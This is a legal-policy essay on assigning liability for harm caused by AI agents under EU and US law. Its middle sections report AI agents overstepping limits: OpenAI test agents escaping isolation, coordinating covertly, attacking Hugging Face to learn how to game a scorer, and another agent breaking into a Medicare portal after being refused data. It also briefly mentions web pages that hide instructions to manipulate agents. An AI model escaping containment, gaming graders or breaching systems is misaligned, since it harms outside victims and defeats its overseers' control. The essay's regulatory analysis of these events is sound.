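Schnurr's hospital uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for those high-risk patients.
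- System D helps to allocate beds and decide on discharges, partly from C's results.

A's vendor then recalibrates its system on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for updates like this, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C tested their systems with the old scores.

Suppose C uses its more sensitive alarm setting for anyone with a risk score of at least 10%, and the old version of A overestimated the risk for elderly patients. An 80-year-old who would have scored 12% under the old version scores 8% under the new one. The new score is more accurate, but it moves the patient to the less sensitive setting. C's vendor never tested that setting on patients like this one, so C may miss signs that the patient is getting worse, and D may recommend an early discharge.

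The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system. Nobody has changed C, but it now behaves differently, and the change to A was allowed. Schnurr finds it unclear where the modification took place and how the vendors and the hospital should share responsibility. The Act also gives little guidance on how companies should tell one another about updates, and A's vendor may not know that the hospital uses C.

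Nugteren points out that the definition treats modifications as separate events, whereas an agent may adapt continuously as it builds up memory or learns during a long task. It is unclear when these gradual changes would require a new assessment.

The Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system, which would help where the agents jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Nugteren observes that the guidelines do not cover separately controlled agents that cause harm by interacting if no combination of them serves such a purpose. Suppose 300 patients each ask an assistant to find an earlier appointment at the same doctor's surgery, and each assistant checks the booking page every ten seconds. The page receives 1,800 requests a minute and may stop responding, so people without an assistant can't book. None of the assistants is high-risk, the patients are private users, and a provider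 with only a few of these customers would see nothing unusual.

Nugteren does not think the AI Act should cover every harm of this kind. If companies' pricing agents start to act like a cartel, for example, competition law may be more suitable.

### A sub-agent joins during the task

V has no written agreement with B, which V's agent found during the task. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a wider problem with the companies that make or maintain agents' tools. Many of them are not providers of a model or a system, so the Act applies to them mainly through contracts. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for those contracts, but these are of little use to companies that don't know they are dealing with each other.

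US credit-reporting law partly fills this gap in B's case, because it binds background-check firms no matter who sends the query. Many other sub-agents fall under no such law. Suppose an applicant submits a reference in Polish, and V's agent pays an unknown firm's agent to translate it. The reference says that the applicant lost the job when the warehouse closed, but the translation says only that the employer dismissed the applicant. The recruiting agent then rejects the applicant because of the dismissal.

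Translation is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the translation firm would probably have no duty under the Act to make its agent accurate, unless a regulator treated the two agents as a single system. Data protection law does apply, and it requires R to have a processor contract with the firm if the firm handles the reference on R's behalf. R could not have signed a contract with a firm it had never heard of, but it could have barred its agent from sending applicants' data to unapproved services.

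### Agents that harm outsiders during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, it ran the tests in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full abilities. Agents got out onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised some of the AI platform Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the activity, but agents using another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

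*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that errors in the test made impossible, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

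The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

A smaller incident had already occurred in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

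The victims in both cases had no contract with OpenAI over these agents. The agents also had no customer, because OpenAI built them and was the only company using them in its tests. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes a different situation at a gym, where a user's AI assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. That assistant had a principal, the user who had asked for the bookings, and presumably a company that supplied it.

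#### OpenAI's role under the AI Act

OpenAI was probably not the provider of the internal model, because it had not put the model on the market, and a company's own use of a system makes it a provider only if that use takes place in the Union. Whether OpenAI was the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol depends on whether it had already supplied that model in the Union.

The definition of a deployer fits better, because OpenAI was using the agents under its own authority. But a deployer's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and neither a hacking test nor research on medical spending is listed as a high-risk use. Calling OpenAI an "operator", the Act's collective term, would add no duties.

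OpenAI could also rely on the research exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". Schnurr explains that this means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that it complies with the Act.

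The exemption probably applied when the hacking test began, because OpenAI had planned to isolate the test. It is less clear whether it still applied once the agents reached a real company. The definition refers to the aim of the test, which favours OpenAI, but a regulator could reply that the attack plainly took place outside a laboratory. The Medicare agent is harder to defend under this exemption, because it was already dealing with real government websites before it broke into one.

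Losing the exemption might make little difference, because the Act sets out a procedure for real-world testing only for high-risk systems. That procedure requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models.

The Act's preamble provides an argument against OpenAI because its exemption for models used purely internally does not cover those that pose systemic risk, as a highly capable hacking model might. If the Act's duties for such models applied, OpenAI would have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU's voluntary code of practice lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks providers must always assess. But a preamble cannot override the Act's articles, and the article on research exempts testing before release without mentioning systemic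 risk.

#### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws that do not depend on any of these definitions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the grounds as the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither ground requires OpenAI to have released the model or had a customer for it.

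The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The state wants court orders to change the company's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000, and the orders would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. But a court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled.

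Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Its agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they took the compromised software offline and fixed what they had found. The tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

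OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a reason to regulate the other labs too, but it does not make the attack less foreseeable.

Hacking law would be less certain to apply. Under the appeals court's reasoning in the Perplexity case, the agents would be only tools, and OpenAI itself would have accessed the victims' computers. But hacking offences generally require intent, and OpenAI describes its models' actions as unintended.

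### Everyone has a duty but no one sees enough

In other cases the law names several parties, and each sees only part of what happened. *Regulating AI Agents* calls this the "many-hands problem". Under the AI Act, companies further down the chain are expected to manage risks using information from their suppliers, but that information may arrive too late or lack the necessary detail.

A provider's duty to report a serious incident depends on being able to see the cause. It has to report once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. In the test case, neither company would see an obvious error in its own logs. B's logs contain an ordinary query and a correctly labelled answer, and V's contain a criminal record followed by a rejection.

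Even if both companies filed reports, the regulators might not connect them. Nugteren notes that providers of general-purpose models report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each provider can report only what is in its own logs. Users and researchers may notice a pattern across several companies' systems, but the draft guidelines on incident reporting included no way for them to report it.

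In the study of failed tasks that Nugteren cites, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it is to find the cause of a failure even with complete logs. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Human experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive mistake, meaning the earliest step at which a correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then asked language models to find both by reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowing the search to half of the log.

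The best method identified the agent responsible for a failure only slightly more than half the time. If each agent belonged to a different company, a regulator relying on that method would blame the wrong company nearly half the time. Newer models may reduce the error rate, but the human experts were also unsure about some cases, which suggests that some failures have no single clear cause.

A more recent investigation by METR used about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board to identify the agent that had started the board and another that had coordinated much of the work. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received tasks that originated with that coordinator. The investigators could trace this partly because all the agents belonged to one company, which had most of the records and agreed to share them. If the agents had belonged to 20 companies, investigators would have had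 to get logs from each one.

Sometimes the public cannot tell which company's agent was involved. AAP reports that a government AI institute did not name the agent behind a breach involving fake identities. A researcher at the non-profit CivAI thought the agent was probably Anthropic's, and Anthropic said it was investigating and asking the institute for details.

### How far existing duties reach

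One reply is that existing law already binds somebody in most cases. Nannini and colleagues argue that the AI Act's general categories cover agents, and data protection, employment and consumer law also apply. This reply is persuasive for several of these cases, but not all.

It works well for sub-agents in high-risk systems. Article 15 of the AI Act requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including errors arising from "interaction with natural persons or other systems". V therefore has a duty that covers B's label and the bad translation. It can meet this duty without knowing either firm, for example by having its agent ask the applicant before relying on damaging information from outside. V could object that it can't foresee every service its agent might find. Nugteren accepts that providers can't test every possible partner, but thinks the risks are becoming harder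 to call unforeseeable as agents from different companies routinely work together.

The hospital's problem is mostly one of getting information to the right party. As the deployer of all four systems, the hospital must monitor each of them, and the Act also requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems as part of their monitoring after sale. C's vendor can do this analysis if someone tells it about the update to A. The hospital is well placed to tell the vendor because it connected the systems, but it may not realise that the update matters.

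Who has the duties for high-risk systems in the case of the office agent that cut people's shifts depends largely on how its provider sold it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the provider would have had those duties from the start if it had not consistently excluded high-risk uses. If it had consistently excluded them, nobody would have the duties when the drift began. R would acquire them, at the latest, if it noticed what the agent was doing and decided to keep using it that way, because R would then have chosen the purpose itself. Data protection law binds R throughout, but R may not find out what the agent is doing until an employee complains.

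Under the AI Act, no party has a duty to consider the combined effect of many low-risk agents, such as the crowding of the surgery's booking page. This gap does little harm here because the surgery can limit the number of requests itself. It would matter more if the agents were trading shares or buying up scarce medicines, where other laws might not cover the combined effect either.

The most serious gap is in the rules for testing before release. OpenAI was easy to identify and was the company best able to prevent the attack, but the AI Act probably gave it no duty to do so. General law can fill part of the gap, as California is trying to do, but a nuisance claim does not set rules in advance for how to isolate a test or how soon to warn a victim. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for AI model developers.

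California's SB 53 comes closer, because it binds the largest developers whether or not they have released a model and covers catastrophic risks from internal use. But a break-in that causes no deaths and only limited damage is far below its threshold for a catastrophe. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that such laws may miss highly capable agents that smaller companies develop or use.

Where several companies have duties but none can see the whole chain, the difficulty is proof. Regulators need access to logs and enough staff to read them. A new definition would not help much, because the law already names enough parties. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, spread across six units with many other tasks, and according to *Regulating AI Agents* it pays senior technical staff far less than the UK's AI Security Institute. The AI Act also gives individuals no right to sue. The rejected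 applicant could complain to a national authority, which would have to obtain the records of companies that the applicant can't name.

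## Where the definitions catch too many

Closing these gaps with broader definitions risks overreach, which takes three forms that need different remedies.

### Three tests

A law may bind someone who cannot affect the risk. The test is whether that person's perfect compliance would make the harm less likely or smaller. A duty on bank K to prevent wrong hiring decisions fails the test because K sees only the payment, so the definition should leave K out.

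Other people can reduce the risk, but only at a cost far above the benefit. In the notation of Shavell's model, a duty that costs x and lowers the probability of a harm h from p(0) to p(x) is worth its cost only if x < [p(0) − p(x)] × h. Regulators can estimate these numbers only roughly, so a duty overreaches only when its cost is many times the benefit. Lawmakers can then lighten the duty instead of removing it.

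A law may also bind so many parties that each relies on the others, a problem that game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a single audit costing €10,000 would reveal a flaw in an agent chain, and every company with a duty to audit loses €100,000 if nobody does it. A company that has the duty alone will always do the audit. If n companies have it and cannot see what the others do, each skips the audit with probability q, at which skipping costs as much on average as auditing:

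q^(n−1) × €100,000 = €10,000

When two companies are responsible for the same audit, each skips it 10% of the time, and nobody does it in 1% of cases. With five companies, those figures rise to 56% and 5.6%. If the five would share a single loss of €100,000 equally, nobody does the audit in 42% of cases. A definition catches too many companies if releasing one of them would make the rest take more care. Giving each company a different task avoids the problem.

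### Software authors as money transmitters

US federal law makes it a crime to run a money transmitting business without the required licence or registration, or to transmit money that the business knows comes from crime. Money transmitting includes transferring funds for the public "by any and all means", and the statute's examples are wires, cheques, faxes and couriers.

Prosecutors applied this law to Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' cryptocurrency and lets them withdraw it to new addresses, which hides where it came from. The Justice Department indicted Storm and Roman Semenov in 2023, according to DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), an update from an advocacy group that supports Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business,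 but reached no verdict on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge set the retrial on those charges for 26 April 2027. Storm's request for an acquittal was still pending in August 2026.

The first test gives different results for different parts of Storm's work. The founders had given up the power to change the core programs in 2020, so Storm could not hold users' money or stop a withdrawal. He also could not have checked customers there, as a licensed transmitter must. But prosecutors said the founders also ran the website through which most people used the programs, and they could have changed the website. A definition that covered running the website, but not writing the code, would have bound Storm only where he could do something about the risk.

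Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that, at a hearing on the acquittal request, a prosecutor implied that anyone whose money Tornado Cash had mixed with criminals' money might also be liable. Every deposit enlarges the pool and so hides the criminals' money slightly better. But an ordinary user could avoid contributing to this only by not using the service, which would barely reduce the risk, so liability for users would fail the second test.

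The Justice Department has since narrowed its approach. In an April 2025 memo, it said it would stop prosecuting such services for "the acts of their end users". DL News notes that a footnote in the memo still allowed cases against business owners who know they are handling criminal proceeds, which is what prosecutors argued at Storm's trial. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He said prosecutors would not bring even a charge based on knowledge if the software was truly decentralized, only automated transactions between users, and left no third party with custody and control of their assets. For the registration offence, they would now require proof of a more culpable state of mind. Latham & Watkins' *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability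 Under Money Transmission Statute* (2025) contrasts this with a 2001 amendment that punishes unlicensed transmission whether or not the defendant knew a license was required.

Galeotti noted that many developers had relied on earlier regulatory guidance, which Alston & Bird (2025) take to be that issued in 2019 by the Treasury's financial crime unit. That guidance did not bind prosecutors, and the new policy would not bind a later administration, an objection The Rage attributes to Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group. The CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets, could give such a limit the force of law. Its House version protects developers who do not control customers' money. The bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate in September 2026 by 49 to 50, and EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* described it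 as still pending on 22 October.

### The open-source software steward

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The draft alarmed people who write open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Of 131 responses to the proposal, 18 shared to some degree the concerns in the Open Source Initiative's *The ultimate list of reactions to the Cyber Resilience Act*.

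The Python Software Foundation (2023), a charity that supports the Python programming language, feared it could become liable for every product containing Python code. People downloaded Python from its website more than 300 million times a day and downloaded 10 billion packages a month from its public library, all for free. The foundation argued that no developer can imagine every use of a component, and that the potential costs would make it impossible to keep offering Python in Europe. It asked lawmakers to "follow the money" to whoever assembles and sells the final product.

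The foundation's argument is strong on cost, but maintainers can affect the risk. One correction to a widely used component can protect thousands of products, and no single seller can achieve that as easily. In the final Act, the EU therefore neither treated maintainers as manufacturers nor released all of them. It created the open-source software steward, an organization that gives sustained support to the development of specific open-source software intended for commercial use and ensures that the software remains viable. A steward must:

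- document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities
- cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy if they give reasons for asking
- report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as far as the steward is involved in the development
- report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

The authorities can order a steward to correct a breach but cannot fine the steward. They can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, and stewards' reporting duties appear to start then too, because they are in a separate article from the manufacturers' duties.

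Only organizations can be stewards. Someone who contributes code to a project that others control has no duties. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidance of July 2026, responsibility for open-source software lies with those who publish it and control its development and releases. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* adds that not every project needs a steward. For a project without one, the Act relies on the due diligence that manufacturers must exercise over the components they build into their products.

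The EU also narrowed a rule that the foundation had criticised. In the draft, anyone who substantially modified a product became its manufacturer, so a volunteer who improved public code could have counted as one. The final rule applies only to people who also supply the modified product commercially, and it usually covers only the part that the modification affects.

In *EU's Cyber Resilience Act Passes with Wins for Open Source* (2024), the Python Software Foundation welcomed the changes to the act but said it would watch how the open source steward, a category new to European law, worked in practice. Rybczynska (2025) observes in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that the role still raises many questions about what stewards are responsible for.

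### Three broad definitions applied to agents

Suppose a law counted every business whose website an agent visits as a deployer. A café that once employed an applicant would become a deployer if V's agent visited its website to confirm that the café exists. As the deployer of a high-risk system, the café would have to oversee and monitor an agent it can't see. The café could not have stopped the agent from misreading B's record, so the definition fails the first test for that error.

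The café does have some influence, because outdated information on its page might make the agent doubt an honest applicant. If compliance cost €2,000 a year and lowered the chance of a €50,000 loss from 0.02% to 0.01%, the expected benefit would be €5. A website owner can cause serious harm by hiding instructions in a page to manipulate visiting agents, but lawmakers can prohibit that without making every café a deployer.

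A definition of "provider" that included every employee who writes instructions for an agent would cover people who cannot carry out a provider's duties. A recruiter who tells the agent to reject anyone with a criminal record clearly affects the risk, but cannot produce technical documentation for V's system or pay for a conformity assessment. If 60 recruiters at R wrote instructions, each could assume that someone else had checked how the instructions worked together. R can review all the instructions and train the people who write them, so the duty belongs with R. The AI Act's definition of a provider mostly avoids this problem, and Schnurr's worry about office assistants concerns employers, not individual staff.

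Someone who publishes a free tool is a harder case. Suppose a student publishes a program that compares names, and B's agent uses it to search criminal records. The student could make the program more accurate but does not know what people use it for. Requiring the student to describe the program's known limits would be useful and take little work. But testing it for hiring would cost more than most students could afford, and if that were also required, B might test less because it expected the student to have done so.

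Galeotti argued that "developers of neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not answer for other people's misuse. Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* quotes the passage while arguing that little had changed. Galeotti's principle protects the student from answering for a fraudster's misuse, but it helps less in B's case because B used the program for its intended purpose, comparing names.

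### The usual limits and what they let through

A knowledge requirement binds people only if they know about a problem or have reason to. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a distributor must act if it has reason to believe, from information in its possession, that a product breaks the rules. This spares distributors from investigating every product, but, like Colorado's exemption for makers of components, it can also reward ignorance. If a similar rule exempted the student until the student knew about the use in hiring, one bug report from a recruiter could end the exemption, so the student would have a reason to stop reading bug reports. Binding people who should have known would remove that reason, but it would also make the student less certain of being exempt.

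Size thresholds spare companies that can't afford to comply. Headcount, which Colorado's 2024 law used, is an especially poor measure for agents because a firm with five employees could screen a million applicants. The Cyber Resilience Act's concession is narrower. Small manufacturers aren't fined for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning, but they still have to give the warning and meet the security requirements.

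Exemptions for free software depend on what counts as free. Under the Commission's guidance, as Orrick explains, software with no price can still count as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services, or requires users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Offering paid support separately does not by itself make software commercial, so the exemption can cover a tool that thousands of businesses depend on. Under the Act, manufacturers should check such tools, but the Act generally does not cover software that runs only on a supplier's servers. If V hosted its agent and used the student's program, V and the student might both have no duties under this Act. From December 2027, the AI Act would still require V to make a hiring agent secure, but not an agent whose use is not high-risk.

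Lawmakers also exclude passive infrastructure, such as payment networks and websites that only store software. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting code does not by itself make a company a distributor, though hosting as part of sustained support for a project can make an organization a steward. The exclusion is too generous when it covers a host that influences its users' choices. For example, V's agent might have found B in an online directory that ranks agents and earns a fee for each referral. Such a directory influences which agent gets the work, unlike one that only lists names.

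A safe harbour protects a party that has taken specified steps. The Cyber Resilience Act presumes that a product meeting recognised EU standards satisfies the requirements those standards cover. This gives manufacturers certainty, but a standard cannot cover risks its drafters did not foresee, and an agent's vendor may replace the model several times before they revise the standard. The Act also provides that reporting a vulnerability does not in itself increase the reporter's liability. This protection has fewer drawbacks because it removes a reason to keep quiet about a vulnerability without excusing it.

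### Restructuring to escape a duty

Critics of these limits object that companies will reorganize to fit them. A firm can publish its code for free and sell advice on using it, or move its agent into a small subsidiary, unless the law counts affiliates together. The Commission's guidance may create another way to avoid the limits. A company that offers free and paid versions of open-source software has a steward's duties for the free one, but an individual who offers a free version falls outside the Act. A founder might therefore publish the free version personally while the company sells the paid one, though the authorities could still look at who really controls the releases.

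A more serious danger is that limits based on control can encourage companies to give up the power to intervene. Under Galeotti's policy, a developer who gives up the power to freeze stolen funds receives protection that a developer who keeps it may lose. Similarly, a vendor that hosts an agent can suspend it when something goes wrong. If the vendor instead releases the software to run on customers' computers, it may lose that ability but also avoid a deployer's duties. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by attaching duties to the release itself, such as testing the agent beforehand.

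Regulators can also look past a company's formal structure. Galeotti said that prosecutors would consider all of a person's conduct and the services they provide. Blockhead's *Obfuscation Clarity Part 3* (2025) welcomes that focus, arguing that the real problem has been how transparent developers are about what they do besides writing code. The Commission's guidance similarly treats donations as a price if users effectively have to donate to get the software. Such tests make a law harder to avoid, but they also leave honest authors less able to tell in advance whether it applies to them.

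Not all restructuring is avoidance. If R moved its recruiting agent into a subsidiary with ten employees, applicants would face the same agent with less protection. If V blocked its agent from using services V had not approved, V might also have fewer duties, but the agent could not have hired B.

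## Rules that name one answerable party

When several companies share a task that causes harm, each can argue that another should have prevented it. A lawmaker can end the argument by choosing one party that must answer for the harm, regardless of what the others did. Seven designs do this, or try to. They have to close five kinds of gaps: an agent drifts into a purpose nobody chose, separately controlled systems cause harm together, an unknown sub-agent joins a task, an agent harms outsiders during a test, or nobody sees enough of the chain to trace the cause.

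### A duty the deployer cannot pass on

A business that carefully chooses an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's mistakes. Courts make exceptions for certain duties, called non-delegable duties. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a garage had overhauled them badly. The driver had no reason to suspect this, but California's Supreme Court held that the duty to keep a car's brakes in working order stays with the driver. The driver could then try to recover any damages paid from the garage.

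A statute could treat hiring the same way. R would be responsible for having a correct basis for each rejection, whether a recruiter, V's agent or B's agent supplied it. R could still negotiate a refund from V, but its contract with V would be no defence against a regulator or an applicant. British financial firms are already similarly responsible for the work they outsource.

In the test case, R would be in breach as soon as its agent rejected an innocent applicant. The regulator could prove this without V's or B's logs, so the duty would work even when the sub-agent is unknown and the cause can't be traced. If the duty covered all decisions about staff, not just those made by high-risk systems, it would also cover the office agent that gradually began cutting slow packers' shifts. It would not help strangers whom a developer's agent harms during a test, because they are not anyone's applicants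 or employees.

Courts probably would not create this duty themselves. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), which concerned a pupil's brain injury in a swimming lesson run by a contractor, the UK Supreme Court largely limited such duties to vulnerable people already in the defendant's care. An applicant has no control over how R screens people, but is not in R's care.

The duty does not overreach as long as it concerns R's decisions, which a recruiter can check, and not every record the agent reads.

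### The Product Liability Directive's ladder

A duty on one company is worth little if that company is abroad or nobody can find it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, deals with this by naming substitutes. It makes companies pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it now counts software as a product. An injured person can work down the following list:

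1. The manufacturer, which includes a company that sells the product under its own name. The maker of a defective component is liable as well if the manufacturer built in or connected the component, or agreed to this.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative.
3. If the EU has neither, the fulfilment service provider, a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching.
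4. If the injured person cannot identify any of these in the EU, each distributor that fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request.
5. On the same terms, an online marketplace that led consumers to believe it was supplying the product itself.

According to Mondaq's *Who's liable now?*, the directive aims to ensure that consumers can always identify at least one accountable party. It comes close to this for a toaster, but less so for an AI agent. Nobody warehouses or packages a download, so the third step rarely applies. The AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the Union from December 2027. That representative would probably count under the directive too.

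The rejected applicant would normally get nothing under the directive, which covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover a lost job or R's 2,700 runaway payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that companies selling agents under their own brand will therefore be liable for injuries but not for lost money.

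Suppose instead that the recruiting agent asks the applicant for access to an online folder of certificates, misreads a message from B's agent, and deletes the family photographs stored there. The applicant could claim from V even if B's message contributed to the loss, and V's terms of service could not exclude the claim. If B's or M's component was also defective and caused the defect in V's product, the applicant could recover the full amount from any of the liable companies, leaving them to divide the cost among themselves.

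V might object that it never approved B. The directive makes a manufacturer liable for a connected component only if it made, authorised or consented to the connection, and it is debatable whether V consented to B by building an agent that finds services for itself. But when deciding whether V's agent is defective, the court must also consider how other products might foreseeably affect the agent when they connect to it. An agent that deletes files because of an unclear message may be defective, whoever sent the message.

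The rules on evidence would help most where nobody can trace the cause. Once the applicant has presented a plausible case, a court can order V to disclose its logs, and must presume a defect if V does not. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the applicant shows is likely but would find excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. V can rebut these presumptions. The same rules would also help a patient harmed by the four linked hospital systems, though the claim could still fail if every system met the directive's safety standard.

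The directive does little about harm caused by tests before release. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Only human beings can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face, a company, could not have used it against OpenAI.

There is little overreach. A distributor with good records only has to answer a letter. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover the student with the name-matching program.

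EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. A late-summer survey, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it, so the directive's rules for naming a liable party will be missing in some countries for a while.

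The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and later withdrew it. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to bring, including claims over discrimination. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided.

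### A company named before the agent runs

The ladder helps people find a responsible company after harm has occurred. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act would instead require a responsible company before a car may drive itself, and a lawmaker could extend this to agents. Any agent able to make payments, sign contracts or log in to other organizations' systems would need an entry in a public register naming a company that has agreed to answer for it. The agent would present its registration whenever it connected to another system.

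V would be the natural company to name for the recruiting agent, because V can change it, and B would be named for its own agent. B could then have seen that the query came from V's agent and refused to answer until V identified the employer. The applicant could also have found B if the agents had recorded each other's registrations.

Even with a register, the law would need a rule for who answers for an error that arises between two agents. For example, the company named for the agent that began the task could also answer for any sub-agent that agent calls. V would then be responsible for the misread label. This responsibility would not depend on how anyone classified the system, so it would also cover an agent that drifts into a new purpose.

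Tests are harder to cover. OpenAI had not planned for its agents to reach the internet, so a rule limited to agents with planned access would have missed them. The law would have to require a named company for any test of an agent capable of breaking out. Even then, an agent that breaks into a system is unlikely to identify itself by presenting its registration.

Whether the design overreaches depends mostly on what counts as one agent. A separate entry for each agent in OpenAI's test would have given a regulator very little information. One entry per product costs less and is easier to check. A person who writes a small agent to book dental appointments should be able to register it in their own name or leave it unregistered. The Automated Vehicles Act requires good repute and financial soundness, which makes sense for a company running driverless cars, but applying the same requirements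 to agents would keep many harmless ones off the internet.

### A gatekeeper

A register has an effect only if somebody turns unregistered agents away. A gatekeeper is a company that controls access to a market or system and must refuse anyone who does not meet the conditions. Brokers are gatekeepers under the US market access rule.

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argued in 1986 that gatekeeping is likely to work only when penalties on wrongdoers are insufficient and the gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to act. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect misconduct at reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if wrongdoers look for another way in.

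Bank K fails the last condition because it cannot detect a bad hiring decision from a payment. A directory through which V's agent finds background-check services would do better, because it could admit only firms that report in a standard form whether they have confirmed a person's identity. B's agent would then have had to answer "no" in a field that V's agent could not easily mistake for a conviction. But if V's agent can also search the web for services, it can still find firms that the directory refuses.

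Making a gatekeeper answerable is better suited than the other designs to harm from many low-risk agents. The company running the surgery's booking page, for instance, can see and limit the requests from all the patients' assistants. This design is of little use in a developer's own tests, where the developer controls the exit and would have to police itself.

The main danger of holding a gatekeeper liable is that it will block too many agents. Suppose a directory is fined €100,000 for each harmful agent it admits, and one agent in a thousand is harmful, but the directory cannot tell which. Each admission then carries an expected fine of €100. If the directory earns €20 from each agent, it will refuse them all. A gatekeeper may also have its own reasons to refuse agents. Amazon, which has blocked Meta's shopping agent, offers its own shopping assistant. Lawmakers could require gatekeepers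 to publish their conditions and admit everyone who meets them. Under a milder rule in the Product Liability Directive, a marketplace that can promptly name a responsible company is not held liable in that company's place.

### One insured operator, as in nuclear law

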